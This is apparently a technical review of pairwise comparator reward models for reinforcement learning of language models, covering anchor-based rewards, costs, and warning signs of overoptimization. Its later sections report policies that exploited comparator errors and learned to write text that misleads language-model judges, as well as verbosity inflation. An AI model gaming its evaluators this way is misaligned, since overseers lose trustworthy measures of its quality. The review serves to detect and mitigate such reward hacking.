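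| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Same, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
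| Same, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

With probabilities as the reward, the comparator beat the scalar model by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but fell behind it on three of the other four tests. Using win counts as the reward instead restored its advantage. With anchors and eight votes, the policy reached 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 35.8%. The gain was smaller, from 32.3% to 34.8%, when the policy answered without reasoning first.

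Language models graded the first three benchmarks, so their scores do not show that people would prefer the new policy. The last two benchmarks have known answers and support the same conclusion. Training on probabilities lowered the score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 4 points, while counting wins against anchors with eight votes raised it by 1.5 points.

Counting wins takes more comparator calls than the probability reward, which alone might explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving both methods the same number of calls to the 3-billion-parameter comparator. Counting wins still scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for wins against anchors. The probability reward reached 32.8% with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities.

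The number of calls therefore does not explain the difference, but these results do not show that counting wins is better than using probabilities. The probability reward used its extra calls on the same single reference, while the win counts used seven or eight different opponents, and that variety may explain the difference. In a related model that rated single responses, 88% of the token probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If a comparator's probabilities are equally extreme, one reference mostly separates a group into winners and losers, whereas eight anchors can place responses on nine levels. The study does not include the obvious further test of averaging the probabilities over the same eight anchors.

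Averaging probabilities over several traces scored 1.3 points lower than the 31.4% that the same comparator's probability reward reached with one call per response, even though an average should give a better estimate than a single trace. These experiments are therefore noisy enough that differences of a point or two between rows of the table deserve little weight.

More anchors and more votes both helped, with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 gave no more or slightly less. Wang and colleagues suspect that a large set contains many near-duplicates. This explanation fits the rule about quality, since a second anchor of the same quality as the first cannot separate any responses that the first could not.

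### What anchors cost and what they stabilise

Wang and colleagues present anchors as requiring less computation than comparing all pairs. Comparing $m$ responses with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ calls, which is fewer than for all pairs only if $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$. They describe this condition as typical, but their main experiment, with eight responses and eight anchors, does not meet it.

| Responses | All pairs | Eight anchors | Most anchors that still save calls |
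|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 64 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 128 | 7 |
| 32 | 496 | 256 | 15 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 512 | 31 |

With 16 responses, using eight anchors takes slightly more comparisons than comparing all pairs, so any benefit at that size has to come from a steadier reward. With 64 responses, using eight anchors takes far fewer comparisons.

Training with anchors was still faster, taking 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for all pairs, even though it needed more than twice as many calls. The study's explanation is that the anchors were precomputed, but comparing responses within a group requires no anchors. A more likely reason is that the comparator can start on a response as soon as the policy finishes it, whereas a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses. Training times on one set-up are also a poor guide to those on another.

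Fixed anchors keep the reward steadier. Anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so the same response would earn less as training went on. This matters less with GRPO, because stronger anchors lower the rewards of the whole group, and subtracting the group's mean removes any shift that all responses share. Without voting, training with anchors scored 0.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training with wins within the group when the larger comparator was used, and 0.6 points lower with the smaller one. With 805 requests, sampling error alone could produce either difference.

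Jia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed references. They considered reusing the best response from an earlier group, but the policy soon surpassed it, so they chose a random member of the current group instead. The two views are compatible because the policy in the *RRC* study trained for about ten hours and may never have surpassed its references. A longer run or a faster-improving policy would need new ones.

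### Fixed references in practice

NVIDIA has replaced its circle of comparisons in two ways. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compared all pairs of responses, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes comparing every response with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open Google model. The comparator scores the responses on several criteria, and the reward is the average of those scores instead of a single overall score. NVIDIA also penalised long reasoning when training this comparator, which made policy training considerably faster.

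The description of the new reward gives no reason for the change and reports no test against the circle. The number of calls can't be the reason, since each scheme takes one comparison per response. A plausible reason is that scores depend on the opponent, so a shared reference puts all responses under the same conditions. Scores also keep some signal after the policy outperforms Gemma, because two responses that both win can still score differently.

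The results depend heavily on who judges. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the winners, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons, and the older and much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3%. Human votes on Text Arena, the current form of Chatbot Arena, show no such lead:

| Text Arena rating | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1413 ± 12 | 1445 ± 7 |
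| Adjusted for style | 1420 ± 12 | 1426 ± 7 |
| Adjusted for factual accuracy | 1441 ± 20 | 1386 ± 12 |

Without adjustment, the 32-point gap means people would prefer the new model in about 45% of direct comparisons. The ratings are preliminary and rest on 2,328 votes for the new model. Matching a model with 4.6 times as many active parameters would still be a good result, but the 18-point lead on the internal benchmark is weak evidence of what people prefer. NVIDIA also used that benchmark to track the policy during training, which makes it a less independent test.

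Neither set of results isolates the effect of the new reward, because the final model learned to imitate several teachers and only one of them was trained with it. That teacher supplied 20% to 30% of the requests in that stage. The votes suggest that the reference is not yet too easy to beat, since a smaller Gemma 4 model was rated 1438 after adjustment for style, above Nemotron 3.5 Super.

*Tournament Style RL*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses fixed references that cover a range of quality. Before training, the developer gathers a small set of references for a task and ranks them by comparing them with one another. During training, each sampled response is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight references, one wrong verdict changes the reward by only one eighth, whereas with a single reference it turns a win into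 a loss.

The ranking shows whether the references cover a range of quality, though it is not used in the reward. It could also expose mistakes by the judge, since a response that beats the best reference should not lose to the worst. Finally, it would allow a binary search. A response that beats the fourth-best of eight references needs no comparison with the weaker ones, so at most four comparisons would place it among all eight. But a single early mistake by the judge could send the search to the wrong half of the ranking.

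*Tournament Style RL* reports that its method clearly beat existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. These human comparisons make its results more relevant to preferences than those of *RRC*, where no people compared the trained policies.

### Training a judge to score single responses

All these schemes keep the comparator and focus on choosing good responses to compare against. The alternative is to use the pair labels to train a pointwise judge, which can then reward a response without comparing it to another. Scalar reward models already work this way. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a judge that writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10.

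The difficulty is that a pair label does not determine the right score for either response. The method therefore has the judge score each response of a labelled pair four times, without showing it the other response, and then compares the two sets of scores. For the chosen response, the reward of score $s_i$ is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i > \bar{s}_{\text{rejected}} + \delta, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

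where $\bar{s}_{\text{rejected}}$ is the average score of the rejected response and $\delta$ is a margin. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the chosen response's average by more than $\delta$. GRPO then computes the advantages separately for each response.

Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, the rejected one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, and $\delta$ is 0. The averages are 6.5 and 5.5. Of the chosen response's scores, only the 5 is too low, so its critique gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get 0.58. For the rejected response, the critique that led to the 7 gets −1.73. Over many pairs, the judge learns to write critiques that lead to higher scores for the kind of response people prefer.

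The training data were about 21,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. Song and colleagues left out pairs with only a slight preference, which raised accuracy, and set $\delta$ to 1 for pairs whose raters found one response much better. When they tried using the preference probability $\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ as the reward, training collapsed because the judge could keep increasing its reward by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

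On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained judge gave up some accuracy. The table shows agreement in percent.

| Model | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B scoring single responses, untrained | 60.4 |
| IRPM judge, 32B, one score | 64.3 |
| IRPM judge, 32B, average of eight scores | 66.1 |
| J1 comparator, 32B | 66.8 |
| Scalar reward model, 27B | 68.3 |

With one score per response, the judge was 2.5 points behind the comparator. Averaging eight scores per response closed most of that gap, partly by breaking ties. The two responses tied in 11.3% of these pairs with a single score each, and in 0.9% with the average of eight.

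The models in that table had different training data, but Song and colleagues also trained three models of the same size on the same 21,000 pairs and tested them on benchmarks of correctness. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the comparator reached 77.7%, the pointwise judge 77.1% and a scalar model 71.6%. The pointwise judge scored 4.7 points lower than the comparator on RM-Bench, which tests small differences in content, and 3.5 points higher on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. In another test, with an 8-billion-parameter model and equal training compute, the comparator led by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

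Fine distinctions are therefore the most likely to be lost, which matters because a policy's responses to one request often differ only slightly. Leaving out slight preferences could make this worse. Measuring accuracy on close pairs, with several human votes per pair, would settle the question better than these averages do.

In return, the judge has the usual advantages of scoring responses separately, such as avoiding order bias. Song and colleagues also describe its scores as comparable across sets of responses. This is reasonable for responses to the same request. But training never compares responses to different requests, so only the scoring guide in the prompt keeps the scale consistent across requests. GRPO does not need scores to be comparable across requests.

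The judge is also faster during policy training. The table gives times in hours on the same hardware, with RM-R1 as the comparator.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Comparator (RM-R1) | 60 | 108 | 168 |
| Pointwise judge (IRPM) | 82 | 47 | 129 |

A developer who trains several policies with the same judge saves 61 hours on each of them compared with the comparator.

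The quality of the resulting policies is harder to compare. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of reward and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has known answers. Training with one score per response raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a better result than with the RRM comparator. Using four scores per response raised accuracy to 56.6%, enough to beat RM-R1, the strongest comparator, but took as much computation as the comparators did. The set-up that saved a lot of time was therefore not the one that beat RM-R1.

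In this comparison, RRM also judged each response against four opponents, which took 32 calls for a group of eight responses, while the pointwise judge made eight. The study did not test a comparator with one fixed reference, which would also need only eight calls.

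## What happens when a policy is trained against the comparator

A test set measures a comparator's accuracy on responses collected in advance. During training, the policy writes new responses and learns to write more of whatever the comparator rewards, including responses the comparator rewards by mistake. An error too rare to affect a benchmark score can therefore come to affect most of the policy's responses.

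Suppose that one response in 1,000 has a feature that makes the comparator wrongly prefer it every time. On a test set, this lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If each training step raises the odds of such a response by 1%, these responses will make up 2% of the policy's output after 300 steps, about half after 700 and 95% after 1,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect by training policies against small scalar reward models, with a larger one in place of human raters. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the score used for training kept rising.

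### A strong model in place of human raters

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with generative judges. All labels came from the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of human raters. It labelled the training data for smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and then graded the policies trained against those judges with GRPO.

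The pairwise part of the study used two trained comparators, each with 8 billion parameters. One gave its verdict directly. The other learned to imitate the stand-in's reasoning traces and then went through reinforcement learning. The direct comparator matched the stand-in's label on 90.0% of held-out pairs, and the reasoning comparator did so on 94.8%. During policy training, each response's reward was its win rate against the rest of its group, so training took about six times as long as with a judge that scored single responses.

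When the policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was trained against the direct comparator, it learned to exploit the comparator's errors and scored poorly with the stand-in. When it was trained against the reasoning comparator instead, it scored very high with the stand-in. It also reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2, about the same as OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model.

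When the researchers read the policy's responses, they found that it had learned to write text that misleads language-model judges and had not become as good as o3. These responses misled the comparator, the stand-in and GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard and played no part in the training. A policy trained against a single-response judge learned to do the same, and repeated changes to the stand-in's prompt did not stop it. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone has also read the responses.

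The single-response judges also show that agreement on a fixed test set can reveal very little. The table gives their agreement with the stand-in as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the stand-in | Stand-in's final rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct, with the stand-in's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
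| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the stand-in's traces | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the stand-in's traces | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement still produced policies that the stand-in rated poorly. Two 4B judges produced opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than a point. Larger direct judges only delayed the decline, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it.

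Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the stand-in's reasoning is essential. But the judges may also have learned the stand-in's weaknesses, so text that misled the judges would also mislead the stand-in. The way these policies earned their high scores fits that explanation well.

### When the more accurate comparator trains the worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking of direct and reasoning comparators on story writing. As a stand-in for human judgment, the researchers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes on pairs of human-written stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels to train comparators with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then used those comparators to train policies with an online form of DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each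 prompt, the comparator judged them in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs with conflicting verdicts.

The reasoning comparators were more accurate at every size, but the direct comparators produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. More training could also make a comparator less useful. One reasoning comparator produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

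The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning comparators learned from verdicts alone, like the reasoning judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In both studies, the judges that did best worked most like the stand-in, which reasons before it grades in Liu and colleagues' study and gives only a verdict in Raychev and colleagues'. A judge's good result may therefore reflect its resemblance to the stand-in more than the quality of its reward.

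Further checks on the stories support this caution. Another language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from the direct comparators in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the direct comparator opened with the same line. People would probably notice this repetition quickly, but the comparator can't detect it because it is given only one pair at a time.

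A larger comparator helps more consistently. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 when trained against a direct comparator of the same size, and 1719 when trained against one with 14 billion parameters.

### Controlling length

Policies trained against a comparator often become more verbose. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making responses longer, while training against a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable.

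When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy's output quickly grew longer, even with a 235-billion-parameter comparator. Most of the extra text was in the policy's reasoning, which the comparator never saw. NVIDIA therefore does not count this as reward hacking, which it defines as exploiting a reward model's errors. The policy was using more computation to get better rewards, although chat requests rarely need long reasoning.

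The correction compares each response's length with the others in its group. If $\ell_i$ is the length of the reasoning in response $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

so the shortest reasoning gets 1 and the longest gets 0. The final answers get weights in the same way, and the reward becomes

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar w^{\text{reasoning}}\big) + 0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{answer}} - \bar w^{\text{answer}}\big),$$

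where $\bar w$ is the group's average weight. Here is the reasoning part of the correction for the four letters of condolence, using their rewards from NVIDIA's circle and invented lengths:

| Letter | Base reward | Reasoning tokens | Weight | Correction | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.00 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.28 | 3.72 |
| b | 3.25 | 600 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 3.22 |
| c | 2.75 | 400 | 0.75 | +0.09 | 2.84 |
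| d | 1.00 | 200 | 1 | +0.22 | 1.22 |

The order stays the same, so the worst letter gains little from being short. Between two letters of equal quality, the correction favours the one with less reasoning.

One weakness is that the correction always differs by half a point between the shortest and the longest reasoning, whether their lengths differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. When all lengths are similar, the correction adds a difference that has little to do with verbosity.

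NVIDIA also gives a bonus of 0.5 to the response with the shortest reasoning, and another to the one with the shortest answer, but only if the base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Letter d would get no bonus for its short reasoning. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, and NVIDIA reports no loss of accuracy. It did not test whether people preferred the shorter responses.

A fixed reference response makes it possible to set a hard limit on length. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a loss if its answer is longer than the reference by more than a set percentage, which falls from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones. This rule is simple to apply, but it also penalises a response that is longer for a good reason.

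### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

The effect depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n selection, using 16 candidates per request, mostly on tasks with known answers. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so the candidates contain few unusual errors that the reward model might score highly. A feature that occurs in one response in 1,000 would appear in only 1.6% of groups of 16.

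Benchmark scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 scalar reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies. Some higher-scoring reward models did clearly worse because they started from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They did not test whether this advice applies to comparators.

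Lai and colleagues provide more direct evidence on comparators. They trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with two comparators, rewarding it for beating a fixed reference. The table shows the comparators' accuracy in percent.

| Comparator | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 | Policy kept improving |
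| RRM, 32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 | Policy collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so neither the reward nor the benchmarks gave any warning.

Across all the comparators tested, accuracy on these three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average score. The comparators' HelpSteer3 accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and a correlation over such a narrow range would be weak even if accuracy mattered a great deal. A measure that required both a correct choice and reasons matching those written or summarised by Gemini 3 Pro correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's score, which fits the earlier evidence that rewarding sound reasons helps. Both results come from only a few comparators, and language models graded some of the policy benchmarks.

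*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found weak correlations even for best-of-n. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two alternatives did worse. All of these correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the test included only six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

A low benchmark score can therefore rule out a comparator, but a high score does not show that it will train a good policy. The outcome also depends on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards. In *RRC*, the comparator lost most of its advantage with probability rewards. A short training run followed by human judgments is better evidence than a few more points of accuracy.

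### Policies that people have judged

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used several reward models to train versions of one language model, then entered these versions in Chatbot Arena, where visitors voted on their responses. Among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results in the human votes.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small blind comparison between a trained policy and the model it started from. By majority vote, human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%. The majority vote of four language models favored the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the starting model in 13.3%. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 85% of the human comparisons and 83% of the model comparisons. In this case,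 the language models agreed closely with people on how often the trained policy was better, but they called fewer ties.

This test shows that training helped, but not that the reward used was better than another. Jia and colleagues' human evaluation of creative writing has the same limitation.

### Signs to watch during a run

**Reward rises while outside judgments do not.** *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which studies scalar reward models, treats a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of reward hacking. Win rates within a group cannot show whether the policy is improving, so Liu and colleagues also compared their policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

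A judge from another model family is a useful check, but the misleading text that Liu and colleagues found also worked on judges outside the training loop, so regular human votes are necessary. A hundred votes comparing the current policy with an earlier version are enough to reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. Reading responses also helps. If 5% of them share an odd feature, a person who reads 60 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

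**Responses grow longer or more alike.** Developers should track reasoning length and answer length separately, since the comparator may see only the answer. Counting how many responses share an opening line takes almost no computation and would have exposed the repetitive stories.

As a policy's responses to the same request become more alike during training, more pairs are close, and the order in which the comparator sees the two responses is more likely to decide the verdict. A developer can track this by regularly running the comparator on a few hundred pairs in both orders and recording how often the first response wins and how many verdicts change when the order is swapped.

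**The spread of rewards shrinks.** In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most policies trained against direct judges eventually received the maximum score of 9, which left almost no difference in reward between good and bad responses. GRPO hides this shrinkage because it divides by the standard deviation, so developers need to record the spread before that step.

Win rates within a group never become equal in this way, but their spread is still informative. With 16 responses and all pairs compared, the standard deviation of the win rates is 0.31 if the comparator's verdicts form a consistent ranking and about 0.13 if they are random. A fall towards 0.13 means the rewards are becoming mostly noise.

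When these signs appear, an earlier version of the policy may be better than the latest one. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, which lasted about 460 steps, policies trained with direct comparators lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, and those trained with reasoning comparators lost 130. The largest policy trained with a reasoning comparator peaked at around step 130. Developers should therefore save versions throughout the run and use human votes to choose between them.
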